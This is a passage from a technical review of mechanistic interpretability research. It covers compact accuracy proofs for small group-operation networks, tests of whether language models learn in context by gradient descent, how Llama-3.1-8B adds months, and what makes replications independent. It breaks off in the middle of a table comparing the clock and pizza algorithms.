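Wu and colleagues found that the neurons are organised around sets of vectors that the representation's matrices rearrange among themselves. The triangle's corners are one such set. For $S_5$, a typical set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The network has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, $b$ and $b'$, and together these neurons give the answer $z$ the score

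$$-\sum_{b,b'}\bigl(b\cdot\rho(z)b'\bigr)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(b\cdot\rho(x)a-a\cdot\rho(y)b'\bigr),$$

where $\rho(x)$ is the matrix for $x$ and $a$ is a fixed vector that all these neurons share. A trained network usually contains several such groups of neurons and adds up their scores.

The formula accounts for both earlier observations. Each neuron's weights are combinations of entries in the representation's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues noticed. The neuron for $b$ and $b'$ outputs zero whenever $xy$ moves $b'$ to $b$, because the two terms inside the ReLU are then equal. When the neuron is active, it lowers the scores of answers that move $b'$ to $b$, relative to other answers. This is the elimination that Stander and colleagues described. Wu and colleagues prove that a set of input weights has both earlier properties exactly when it comes from vectors of this kind.

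They also found how the neurons combine. Because the matrices only rearrange the vectors, the sum over all pairs depends on $x$, $y$ and $z$ only through $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which is the identity exactly when $z=xy$. The right answer therefore has the same lead for every pair of inputs. In the triangle example, suppose the dot products of $a$ with the corners are 1, 0 and $-1$. The right answer then scores 2, two wrong answers score 0.5, and the other three score $-1$. The lead is 1.5 for all 36 pairs of shuffles, so checking one pair is enough to establish it.

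The new account also explains why networks trained on $S_5$ learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same dimension. The smallest suitable set for the common one has five vectors, which requires at least 25 neurons, while the smallest for the rare one has ten, which requires at least 100. Ranking all the representations by the size of their smallest set matches the order of how often networks learn them, but ranking them by dimension does not. This is good evidence for the account because the frequencies came from earlier work by Chughtai and colleagues and were not used in the accuracy proofs.

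### Results for 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$ and ran three verifiers on each. Trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were perfectly accurate. The verifier based on the researchers' own explanation took 0.75 seconds and gave an average lower bound on accuracy of 50.4 percent. The verifier based on the coset account gave a bound of 0 percent for every network.

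Almost none of the networks had a bound near the average of 50.4 percent. The bound was close to 100 percent for about half of them and zero for most of the others. It was at least 95 percent for 45 percent of the networks. Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and concluded that their explanation held for 55 percent of the networks, where the average bound was 91.7 percent. These networks account for nearly all of the overall average, since 55 percent of 91.7 is 50.4.

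In the other networks, the researchers found that the vector $a$ varied between neurons or that some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Networks with a varying $a$ also tended to have larger weights and a higher loss. The figure of 91.7 percent shows that when a network has a constant $a$ and a complete set of pairs, its remaining differences from the idealised network are usually small enough for a high bound. It is not an independent success rate, because the verifier itself requires both conditions. The zeros are also informative because they led the researchers to networks they did not yet understand, even though all 100 had the two properties from the earlier accounts.

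A high bound proves only that the network is accurate, which trying every input would also prove without any explanation. The evidence for the mechanism is that using it makes the proof take less computation than trying every input. This saving depends on the fact that only $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$ matters, so another explanation with the same symmetry might save as much. The saving was modest in this experiment, although the verifier's theoretical advantage over brute force grows in proportion to the size of the group.

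A similar proof for in-context regression would have the same limitation. Gross and colleagues' approach allows any measure of performance, so the proof could give an upper bound on expected squared error. Suppose a linear attention layer trained on ten examples in ten dimensions had exactly the form the theorems predict, but with a learning rate of 0.45 instead of the best rate, 0.476. Without running the layer on any prompt, we can use the error formula for a single step to calculate an error of 5.25, compared with 5.24 at the best rate. The calculation is the same whether the layer's arithmetic is called gradient descent or kernel smoothing.

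### What the coset account's zero means

The zero for the coset account means that Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from it. Their verifier averaged each neuron's weights over the cosets and assumed the worst case for everything the account did not specify. The averaged networks scored the right answer highest, but the bound on how far their outputs could be from those of the trained networks was much larger than the right answer's margin. The account does not cover biases, but training new networks without them did not help.

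Wu and colleagues do not conclude that the coset account is false. They acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary, and that translating an informal explanation into a proof is an informal step. In the examples from Gross and colleagues, one calculation reduced a bound from 63.3 percent to almost nothing, which shows how much the translation can matter. The best reading is that the coset account describes the neurons correctly but leaves out too much to explain the network's accuracy.

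Stander and colleagues had supported their account with interventions, and Wu and colleagues tested how much these could show. They repeated them on 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. This group has no subgroups apart from itself and the one containing only zero, so these networks cannot use the coset method. Every intervention nevertheless changed performance in the same direction as in the $S_5$ networks:

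| Intervention | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 | Accuracy, $S_5$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55% | 99.99% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 3.85% | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's weights | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 99.69% | 100% |
| Replace the ReLU with an absolute value | 99.88% | 100%, to the nearest hundredth |

The interventions therefore could not have distinguished the coset method from at least one other algorithm. Wu and colleagues regard such tests as better at refuting explanations than at confirming them, and compact proofs as better at confirming explanations than at refuting them. A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a bound of zero is only weak evidence against it.

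### A layer that computes an integral

Earlier explanations of networks trained on modular addition, which is also a group operation, had a gap like the one Chughtai and colleagues left. Researchers had described what went into the nonlinear layer and what came out, but had checked the step between only by trying every input. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains that step for a one-layer transformer with constant attention that adds numbers modulo 59.

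Like the modular addition network that Palumbo and colleagues tested, this one represents numbers as angles at a few frequencies. At one frequency, let $s$ be the angle for $a+b$ and $t$ the angle for a possible answer $c$. The score for $c$ should be highest when the angles agree, as $\cos(s-t)$ is. But the layer receives a signal that depends on half the angle, $s/2$, so it has to double the angle. The following identity does this:

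$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl[\cos(s/2+\phi)\bigr]\cos(t+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos(s-t).$$

A layer with finitely many neurons can only approximate the integral, using rectangles to estimate the area under the curve. Each neuron has its own value of $\phi$, which determines the height of its rectangle, and its weights determine the width. This explanation requires the phase of a neuron's output weights to be twice the phase of its input weights. This held almost exactly in the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely.

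The rectangles also allow a proof that takes little compute. Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into a linear half, which is easy to handle separately, and an absolute value half. For the absolute value half, the curve's slope never exceeds 2, so the widths and positions of the rectangles bound the error. The calculation takes one step per neuron and covers every $a$, $b$ and $c$ at once.

For the four frequencies in the main network, the proven bounds on the error were 48 to 70 percent of the integral's average size. The actual errors, found by trying every input, were 3 to 5 percent. The proof therefore supports the general account but guarantees much less precision than the layer has. It also covers only this layer's approximation of the integral and does not bound the network's accuracy.

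Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks. In 100 of them, each neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights. Those 100 networks had 358 combinations of network and frequency, of which 295 had actual errors below 10 percent. For those 295, the median proven limit on the error was 40 percent, compared with 85 percent for a naive limit.

The integral only partly explains the network's scores. They also contain a factor that depends on $a-b$ and nearly vanishes for some input pairs, a known weakness of this method, called the "pizza" algorithm. Most neurons have a weaker component at twice their main frequency, and Yip and colleagues show that this component supports the right answer for exactly those pairs.

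### Errors without a known structure

Yip and colleagues' error bounds exceed the actual errors partly because some rectangles overestimate the area and others underestimate it, so their errors cancel. A proof can account for this only if there is a way to show, with little computation, where the errors cancel. Otherwise, the bound has to be calculated as if they all add up.

The difference between the typical and worst-case total error grows with the number of errors. A hundred errors of size 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. Further layers can widen the difference. If each of ten layers can double an error from the layer before, the worst-case limit grows by a factor of 1,024, even if the real error hardly grows.

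Gross and colleagues found that combining separate approximations can make error bounds very loose, which they identify as a central obstacle to compact proofs. In their transformers, the attention scores come from a product of several matrices, and approximating the whole product by its main direction causes little error. Approximating the matrices one by one takes less computation, but it made the bound on the combined error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting accuracy bound was useless.

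Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, even someone who understood a network's algorithm perfectly might be unable to write a short proof of the network's accuracy, because the proof would also have to deal with everything in the weights that is not part of the algorithm. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour, which might give more realistic numbers but would not be proofs.

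### Attempts on larger networks

Another obstacle is that researchers have had to write a new proof by hand for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a general procedure for constructing proofs from crosscoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to describe the activations of many layers with a single list of features. In principle, anyone who has trained a crosscoder on a network could turn the crosscoder into a proof about that network.

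The main experiments used a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. The procedure gave a meaningful bound for a single feed-forward layer but not for the whole model, because the errors were too large. One source of error is that several features affect the same neuron at once. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30 percent of the total effect on a neuron. Training the crosscoder with an extra penalty raised this to about 60 percent, and the crosscoder reconstructed the activations almost as well as before. This makes a future proof easier but still did not produce a bound for the whole model.

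Researchers often interpret a language model through a stand-in, an auxiliary network that imitates one layer with features that are easier to understand. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove limits on how far a stand-in's output can be from the output it imitates, for GPT-2 and other open language models. The limits hold for all activations in a region around those of a given sentence and its paraphrases.

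In GPT-2, the proven limits on the differences were large and grew so much in later layers that Ladner and Althoff doubt the features can still be interpreted meaningfully. Attacks searching for large differences also found larger ones in later layers, so the increase was not just a weakness of the proof method. Retraining the stand-in for one layer reduced the proven limit by about 90 percent. Even then, the proof could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 most active features would stay in the top 20 when the wording changed, possibly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to paraphrasing.

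These guarantees apply to one layer at a time and only near the chosen sentences, so they do not bound the accuracy of a language model or show that it runs a particular algorithm. Ladner and Althoff leave verifying a whole model to future work because current verifiers cannot handle one. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of the field, also describes a clear gap between mechanistic explanations and safety guarantees.

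## Tests on pretrained language models

Proofs about trained weights do not yet cover a whole language model. To test whether such a model learns from its prompt by gradient descent, researchers have instead compared it with a copy fine-tuned on the examples in the prompt. Dai and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind. They used the dual form of attention to argue that GPT models learn in context by implicit fine-tuning.

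### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples

Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six classification datasets. The models had to rate how positive a film review is (SST-2, SST-5 and MR), classify a sentence as subjective or objective (Subj), identify the topic of a news article (AGNews), and judge whether one statement follows from another (CB).

Each model answered in three settings: without examples, with up to 32 examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning on those examples, with none in the prompt. Fine-tuning took one gradient step per example, in the order of the prompt, and changed only the matrices that produce keys and values. The researchers then asked whether the prompt and the fine-tuning had changed the model in the same way:

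- **Answers.** Of the questions that only fine-tuning had turned from wrong to right, the prompt also got 86 percent right in the smaller model and 89 percent in the larger one.
- **Attention outputs.** The two changes to the attention layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.186 in the smaller model and 0.225 in the larger one. Random changes scored about zero.
- **Attention maps.** These are the scores, before the softmax, that the last position gives to the tokens of the query text. In the smaller model, the prompted model's maps had a similarity of 0.34 to the original model's and 0.44 to the fine-tuned model's. The larger model's figures were 0.36 and 0.43.
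- **Attention to the examples.** The two settings ranked the tokens of the examples in a weakly similar order, with rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.21.

Most of these scores are above their baselines, but far below what two versions of the same procedure should produce. A cosine of 0.186 corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees. The agreement in answers partly reflects how accurate prompting is. On SST-2, the smaller model answered 92.7 percent of all questions correctly with the prompt, so its 91.8 percent accuracy on the corrected ones is unsurprising.

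Averaged over the six datasets, fine-tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy from 55 to 64 percent, while prompting raised it to 75.5 percent. Part of this gap may come from the choice of examples, since Dai and colleagues tried seven sets and kept the one that worked best in the prompt. They also chose a separate learning rate for each dataset. For the smaller model, these ranged from 0.00016 to 0.2, a factor of 1,250. A model that fine-tuned itself during a forward pass would need some way to set this rate, and the dual form does not include one.

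### How rescaling creates similarity

Dai and colleagues rescaled all attention output vectors to length 1 before comparing them. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) showed that this step can make unrelated changes look similar.

Let $z$ be the output without examples. Suppose that the prompt adds a random vector $r$ to it and fine-tuning adds another, $r'$. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so three dimensions are enough to illustrate the problem:

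$$z=(1,0,0),\qquad r=(0,\sqrt3,0),\qquad r'=(0,0,\sqrt3).$$

The changes $r$ and $r'$ have a cosine similarity of zero. But $z+r$ and $z+r'$ both have length 2, so rescaling halves them. Subtracting $z$ then gives the changes

$$\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2},0\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\left(-\tfrac12,0,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Both vectors have length 1 and their dot product is $\tfrac14$, so their similarity is 1/4. Rescaling shortened the part of each vector along $z$, and this shared reduction raises their measured similarity.

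The effect grows with the size of the changes. Perpendicular changes the same length as $z$ would score 0.15, and very long ones would approach 0.5. The averages Dai and colleagues reported fall within this range, although that doesn't prove their changes were unrelated. When Deutch and colleagues repeated the measurement on the smaller model, the average was 0.187 with rescaling and 0.102 without it.

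The attention-map measure has a different flaw. It compares complete maps, so two maps can score as similar just because neither has changed much from the original. When Deutch and colleagues compared only the changes, the average similarity fell from 0.435 to 0.267.

### The same scores without training

Deutch and colleagues then ran the corrected measures on untrained networks, which cannot learn from a prompt. They used one network with entirely random weights and another that kept only the trained layer normalisation and embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output). The table shows averages over three random seeds.

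| Dataset | Outputs, trained | Outputs, untrained | Outputs, trained embeddings only | Map changes, trained | Map changes, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST-5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

On attention outputs, the fully untrained network's similarity scores matched or exceeded the trained network's on every dataset except CB, so this similarity can arise without pretraining. This is consistent with the algebra of the dual form, which also holds for random weights.

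Deutch and colleagues call the result strong evidence against the claim that in-context learning mimics fine-tuning of the model itself. The untrained baseline mainly removes evidence for that claim, while the trained model's low scores are evidence against a close match. The attention-map results are also less negative, because training clearly raised the similarity on SST-5 and Subj. The comparison with untrained networks leaves out AGNews, where the trained model scored highest, at 0.18 for outputs and 0.50 for changes in attention maps.

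### Errors that a layer cannot know yet

Prompting and fine-tuning also differ in how information moves through the network. When a prompt changes the fifth layer's output, the change can depend only on the layers below it, a restriction that Deutch and colleagues call layer causality. Fine-tuning updates the fifth layer's weights using a gradient that depends on the error at the network's output and on every layer in between. An early layer could reproduce that update only if it predicted what the later layers would do.

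They designed a variant of gradient descent that satisfies this restriction. It applies the model's final output step to each layer's vector to predict the next token. It then measures that prediction's error and updates only that layer's attention weights, so no error signal travels down from the layers above.

This variant resembled in-context learning more closely than ordinary gradient descent did. Averaged over the six datasets, the similarity of attention outputs rose from 0.102 to 0.167, and the similarity of map changes rose from 0.267 to 0.336. But both scores fell on AGNews. The similarity of complete maps also fell, from 0.435 to 0.283, which can happen when larger updates move the maps further from the original.

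The improvement does not show that language models use the variant. Deutch and colleagues found that the variant's gradients were much larger than ordinary ones and could not rule out that this explained the improvement. They also reused the old learning rates without a new search. Even the improved scores are low, so the experiment mainly shows that a procedure a forward pass could more plausibly carry out is not a worse match.

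### Different answers after training and prompting

Shen and colleagues compared the resulting answers more directly, mainly with LLaMa-7B, a 2023 language model with seven billion weights. They gave it one to eight examples from AGNews, SST-2, CB or RTE (another test of whether one statement follows from another). They also fine-tuned it on the same examples for 200 passes, at four learning rates.

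Fine-tuned and prompted models differed in accuracy, in their ten most probable next tokens, and in the probabilities they assigned to tokens that appeared in both top-ten lists. Reordering the examples in a prompt changed the outputs much less than switching from prompting to fine-tuning. The difference in accuracy was about the same in four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights.

These results count against the claim that prompting has the same effect as this kind of fine-tuning. But Shen and colleagues also compared models fine-tuned with different learning rates and lengths of training. Except early in training, most pairs of these models had dissimilar outputs too. Low overlap between two models' outputs therefore can't show that only one of them used gradient descent.

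Training for 200 passes on at most eight examples also risks overfitting. With 512 examples instead of eight, fine-tuning accuracy rose from 42 to 69 percent on AGNews and from 49 to 75 percent on SST-2. Shen and colleagues suggest that the prompt mainly helps the model recognise a task it has already learned. This would explain why a few examples improve accuracy so much more in a prompt than in fine-tuning, but it does not specify the mechanism.

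### Whether the order of examples rules out gradient descent

Shen and colleagues also argue that if an algorithm is equivalent to in-context learning, reordering the examples must have the same effect on both. Gradient descent on the average error over all examples gives the same result in any order, but in-context learning in LLaMa-7B does not. Across ten orders of eight AGNews examples, the model's output probabilities varied much more when it was prompted with the examples than when it was fine-tuned on them. They found the same difference in Qwen-7B and GPT-J.

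This rules out an exact match with gradient descent that uses all the examples together but, as Deutch and colleagues point out, not with gradient descent that uses one example at a time. Dai and colleagues had fine-tuned their models in the second way. On dataset B, one pass of this kind gives a prediction of 3 or 5, depending on the order of the examples.

Shen and colleagues did test two variants that depend on order, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, with batches as small as one example. Both were still less sensitive to order than prompting. But they took their measurements every 20 passes, and order matters less the longer training continues. On dataset B, with a step size of 1 per example, a second pass is enough to remove its effect:

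| Order of the examples | After one pass | Prediction | After two passes | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, second | $(5,3)$ | 3 | $(2,3)$ | 3 |
| Second, first | $(2,5)$ | 5 | $(2,3)$ | 3 |

A model that reads its prompt once should therefore be compared with gradient descent after one pass over the examples. The comparison should also check whether a particular reordering of the examples moves both sets of answers in the same direction. Sensitivity to order alone is not evidence for gradient descent. Each position in these models can use only the positions before it, so reordering the examples could change the answer whatever algorithm the model uses.

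### Fine-tuning the model or fitting a smaller one

Dai and colleagues make a claim about gradient descent on the language model's own weights, while von Oswald and colleagues studied gradient descent on a small inner model, such as the vector $w$. Deutch and colleagues call the claim about the model's own weights the strong correspondence and warn that researchers use "gradient descent" for two incompatible things.

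A single attention layer can compute the gradient for linear regression, but computing the gradient of a language model's own loss requires a backward pass through all the model's layers. Deutch and colleagues cite a construction in which a transformer simulates the backward pass of a smaller transformer, but know of no indication that real models do this. Layer causality does not prevent a transformer from fitting a small inner model, because each layer can compute that model's current error from the layers below.

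A language model could turn the examples in its prompt into internal vectors and fit a simple classifier to them, yet answer quite differently from a fine-tuned copy of itself. Evidence against implicit fine-tuning therefore does not rule out this hypothesis.

Shen and colleagues also tried to test this possibility. In one test, they fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single layer, either in the middle of LLaMa-7B or near the end, and the outputs again differed from those of prompting. They acknowledge that they could not search every part of the model that might contain the inner model. More fundamentally, fine-tuning a value matrix on a next-token loss does not imitate the construction of Proposition 1, in which the value matrix stays fixed while the layer changes the data.

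Their argument about weights compares LLaMa-7B's matrices with those in the same construction. If the input and the target each have 4,096 entries, as a token's vector does in this model, the construction's key matrix has 8,192 rows and columns. Only 4,096 of its 67 million entries are non-zero, so more than 99.99 percent are zero. The same is true of the query matrix, and about 75 percent of the value matrix is zero. LLaMa-7B's matrices contained far fewer near-zero weights.

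This shows that the model doesn't contain the construction as written, but it might still perform the same computation, because rotating the keys and queries together can remove the zeros without changing the output. Comparing singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches different directions, would be fairer because rotation doesn't change them. Even then, a language model's matrices are used for many tasks, and the part that performs regression might be small.

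Shen and colleagues found that GPT-J's ability to learn from a prompt stayed about the same between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps while its weights kept changing. They conclude that a proof for one choice of weights is not enough, which is right for a claim about language models in general. But the weights can change while the algorithm they implement stays the same.

A stronger test would start from a more specific hypothesis. For a prompt that lists countries and capitals, researchers would have to specify which internal vectors are the inner model's inputs and targets, which loss it minimises, and where its errors appear. They could then change one of those errors and check whether the answer changes as it would under a gradient step.

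### More recent accounts of in-context learning

Recent theory has made the idea of an implicit weight update more general but no easier to test. Dherin and colleagues derive an identity that holds for arbitrary weights, and they also report experiments with transformers trained on linear regression. In a ten-layer network, they replaced the prompt with the calculated changes to the weights, and the intermediate outputs agreed with the originals to about one part in a million. The algebra already guaranteed this agreement, so the experiment confirms only that the formula stays accurate despite rounding errors in a deep network.

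Their comparison with real fine-tuning is more informative, because the identity doesn't guarantee its result. As the number of examples grew, the implicit updates and stochastic gradient descent reduced the test error in similar ways, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. A natural next step would be to repeat the comparison with an untrained network, given what Deutch and colleagues found with that control.

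Other explanations do not involve gradient descent. In one, the model compresses the examples into a task vector, an internal state that steers it towards the right task. In another, attention heads called induction heads use patterns earlier in the text to predict what comes next. For networks with skip connections, where each layer adds its result to its input, the formula of Dherin and colleagues contains both a weight change and an added vector. They therefore suggest that task vectors and edits to a model's weights are two aspects of the same process. The formula would hold whichever process produced the vector, so it is not evidence for any one of these explanations over the others.

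A language model may also use several algorithms together. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Queloz and Beckmann argue that a language model's outputs come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability, which can reinforce, suppress or replace one another. Their essay is about understanding, but their view also affects how to test claims about algorithms. Disabling one mechanism may have little effect if another can replace it. Finding a mechanism that resembles gradient descent would not show that it produces most of the improvement from the examples in the prompt. A careful researcher would state how much of the improvement the mechanism explains, and on which prompts.

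All these comparisons used language models from 2023 or earlier. Those models' failures to match gradient descent do not establish how current language models learn from their prompts, and neither do the newer results on regression networks.

### How Llama adds months

Tests can be much more specific when the task is simple. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 language model, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents months as points on a circle, and small networks trained on modular addition compute with angles, so one could reasonably guess that the model moves six places round a circle of twelve months.

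Feucht and colleagues found that the model instead adds the numbers in the ordinary way, $6+8=14$, and later converts 14 to February. Both procedures give the same answer, so only evidence from inside the model could distinguish them.

They first used distributed alignment search, restricted to linear maps, to find where the model combines the month with the number of months to add. Just before the feed-forward network in layer 18, they could replace either quantity with one from another prompt and get the predicted answer more than 95 percent of the time. For example, copying the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" made the model answer December. Just after that network, the success rate for replacing the input month fell by about 80 percentage points, while replacing the result worked almost perfectly. The same pattern appeared for weekdays, hours and ordinary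 addition.

The most informative experiments copied the model's state from a prompt for one task into a prompt for another. If the model converts a sum into a month, copying the state for $6+8$ from an addition prompt into any question about months should produce February. The copied state produced the expected answer about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without intervention. The success rate was at least 40 percent for each kind of question (months, weekdays and hours).

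Copying states in the other direction, from month questions into addition prompts, distinguishes the two algorithms more clearly. Two months after January and three months after December are both March, but the sums are 3 (1 + 2) and 15 (12 + 3). A model that moved round a circle of twelve months would have the same state for both. When Feucht and colleagues did this copying, questions with the same answer but different sums produced different numbers. The model gave the predicted number in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as matches, and never answered with a month.

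This method also helped explain some of the model's mistakes. When the model answered a question about months wrongly, such as "What month is twenty months after October?", the copied state still gave the correct sum in 63 percent of interventions. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

Feucht and colleagues trained the maps separately on each task, so the maps could not learn the outcomes of copying between tasks. This makes it less likely that the maps were flexible enough to create the appearance of an algorithm, as happened in the work of Sutter and colleagues. Probes trained only on ordinary addition also worked on the other tasks. They read the sum as angles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, and changing those angles changed the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. However, the angle signals had to be set to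 ten times their normal strength, so other parts of the model probably contribute too.

The researchers also found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of that layer's feed-forward neurons, that write to these angles. Setting their activations to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, while doing the same to all the other feed-forward neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 percent. Most of the remaining errors involved large numbers, so the list probably omits some neurons that represent longer periods. Two of the 28 respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers.

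This is good evidence that Llama-3.1-8B shares an addition mechanism across the tasks. Feucht and colleagues examined only one model and did not study subtraction or questions about the distance between two months. They also did not determine how later layers convert the sum into a month, so that step of the proposed two-step procedure is still unexplained at the level of components.

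## Replication and what makes evidence independent

The evidence that Llama-3.1-8B adds months in the ordinary way comes from one team's work on one model. Other researchers could check the result by repeating the work exactly or by testing the same claim in a new way. These two kinds of check expose different mistakes.

A reproduction runs the original code or analysis again on the same models and data. It can expose a miscopied number, a bug or a step that the paper left out, but not a flaw in the method, because the flaw affects both runs in the same way. For example, Deutch and colleagues repeated a measurement by Dai and colleagues and got almost the same similarity. When they left out a misleading rescaling step, the similarity fell by nearly half.

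A replication tests the same claim with new training runs, models, data or methods. What it can expose depends on what it changes.

| What changes | Error it can expose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The result came from one unusual training run | Only two of Hagiwara's ten runs showed clear signs of the construction |
| Architecture | The algorithm depends on a particular component | Networks without learned attention may add numbers differently |
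| Training data | The algorithm works only on inputs like those in training | The network of Hill and colleagues failed in directions that its training inputs never covered |
| Method of analysis | The measurement produced the result | Nonlinear maps found algorithms in untrained networks |
| Research team | One group's habits or unstated choices shaped the result | Cruz tested patterns of chess moves that Jenner and colleagues had rarely included |

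A replication that changes everything at once gives stronger support if the result holds, but if it doesn't, nobody can tell which change was responsible. Changing one thing at a time shows what the result depends on.

Lan and colleagues point out that many reproductions, replications and small counter-results exist only in forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where other researchers can't easily find them. If failures are harder to find than successes, a reader who counts the successes will be too confident in the claim.

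### How much a second success adds

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a claim about a network has a 20 percent chance of being true. A test of the claim has a 90 percent chance of passing if the claim is true and an 18 percent chance if it is false.

Out of 1,000 such claims, 200 are true and 180 of those pass. Of the 800 false claims, 144 pass. So a claim that passes has a 180/324, or about 56 percent, chance of being true. How much a second pass raises that chance depends on how the two tests are related.

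| Second test | True claims that pass both | False claims that pass both | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merely repeats the first | 180 | 144 | 56% |
| Shares a flaw with the first | 162 | 86 | 65% |
| Independent of the first | 162 | 26 | 86% |

In the middle row, a shared flaw makes both tests pass 80 of the false claims (10 percent). Each test still passes 144 false claims in total, so it passes 64 of the other 720, and only about 6 of those 64 also pass the other test.

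After two similar successes, a different kind of test is much more informative than another similar one. If a third test with the same flaw also passed, the probability that the claim is true would be about 64 percent, slightly lower than before, because the flaw always produces a pass while a true claim sometimes fails the test. If a third test without the flaw passed, the probability would rise to about 90 percent.

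An independent test is also valuable because, unlike a repeat of the first test, it can fail after the first has passed. In this example, that failure would reduce the probability from 56 to 13 percent.

Nobody knows these probabilities for a real claim about a network. The practical question is whether one mistake could have produced both results.

### What the early gradient-descent papers share

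Akyürek's team and von Oswald's team investigated the same hypothesis in parallel. They shared no authors, but both teams included people at Google Research, and von Oswald's team thanked Dale Schuurmans, an author of the other paper, for comments. Their shared experimental design matters more than these links. Both teams built on the regression experiments of Garg and colleagues, drew the hidden vectors from a normal distribution, and trained transformers directly on the regression task.

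The details differed considerably:

| | von Oswald and colleagues | Akyürek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main network | One or more layers of linear attention | 16 layers with softmax attention and feed-forward networks |
| Inputs | Ten dimensions, uniform | Eight dimensions in the main comparison, normal |
| Input and target | In the same position | In separate positions |
| Training loss | On the final query only | On every target in the prompt |
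| Closest algorithm without noise | One gradient step for a single layer, GD++ for deeper networks | Least squares |

A coding error or an odd choice of input format is unlikely to explain both sets of results. But the teams found different algorithms, so neither result replicates the other. When Akyürek and colleagues tested their main network without noise, least squares matched it much better than ridge regression, one gradient step, or one pass of gradient descent that took the examples one at a time. The papers agree only on the broader claim that transformers trained on linear regression behave like standard regression methods.

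How independent two results are also depends on the claim they support. For the narrow claim that a trained layer of linear attention takes one gradient step, the later theorems are the best independent support for the experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, because no single coding bug or proof error could affect both. The theorems and experiments both assume linear attention and randomly generated regression tasks, but this doesn't weaken the support because the narrow claim includes those conditions.

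The experiments within each paper are less independent. Von Oswald and colleagues guarded against an error in any one measure by using several, and against an unusual run by training from five seeds. But all the networks came from the same training procedure, so an effect of that procedure could appear in every comparison. The probes and output comparisons of Akyürek and colleagues have a similar limitation.

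The hand-built constructions do not depend on any training run or on each other. But one correct proof is enough to show that a transformer can run gradient descent, so a second is useful mainly because it covers a different architecture.

As evidence that language models learn from prompts by gradient descent, the results on trained regression networks are not independent of one another. They all depend on the assumption that training on ordinary text produces the same algorithm as training on regression, which may be false. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesised that language models use similar mechanisms, but expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. Dai and colleagues avoided the assumption about training by studying pretrained models, but untrained networks later showed much of the similarity they had reported between in-context learning and fine-tuning.

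The early experiments also all used inputs that varied equally in every direction in their main tests, which makes gradient descent harder to distinguish from Newton's method. The correlated inputs that Fu and colleagues used reduce this problem.

### Two ways to add on a clock

The research on modular addition is a better example of replication, because several teams studied the same task and sometimes the same trained networks. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reported that a small transformer adds numbers as angles on a circle, the method that Palumbo and colleagues later tested. The angle for a number $a$ is $wa$, where $w=2\pi k/p$, $p$ is the modulus and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. The network adds the angles by identities such as

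$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb .$$

Each possible answer $c$ gets the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which the network adds up over several frequencies.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this the clock algorithm. It mainly requires multiplying a coordinate of $a$ by a coordinate of $b$, which attention can do. To test whether networks need attention for this task, they trained one transformer with standard attention and another with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight. Both learned to add modulo 59.

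The standard network showed signs of the clock algorithm, so a different team reproduced that part of the earlier result. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the other network uses a different method, which they call the pizza algorithm. It averages the positions of the two numbers on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by identifying that line. This requires absolute values instead of products, and ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values because $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

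The resulting score is

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. On an ordinary clock face with twelve numbers, four pairs whose sum is 4 modulo 12 give the following scores for the correct answer:

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
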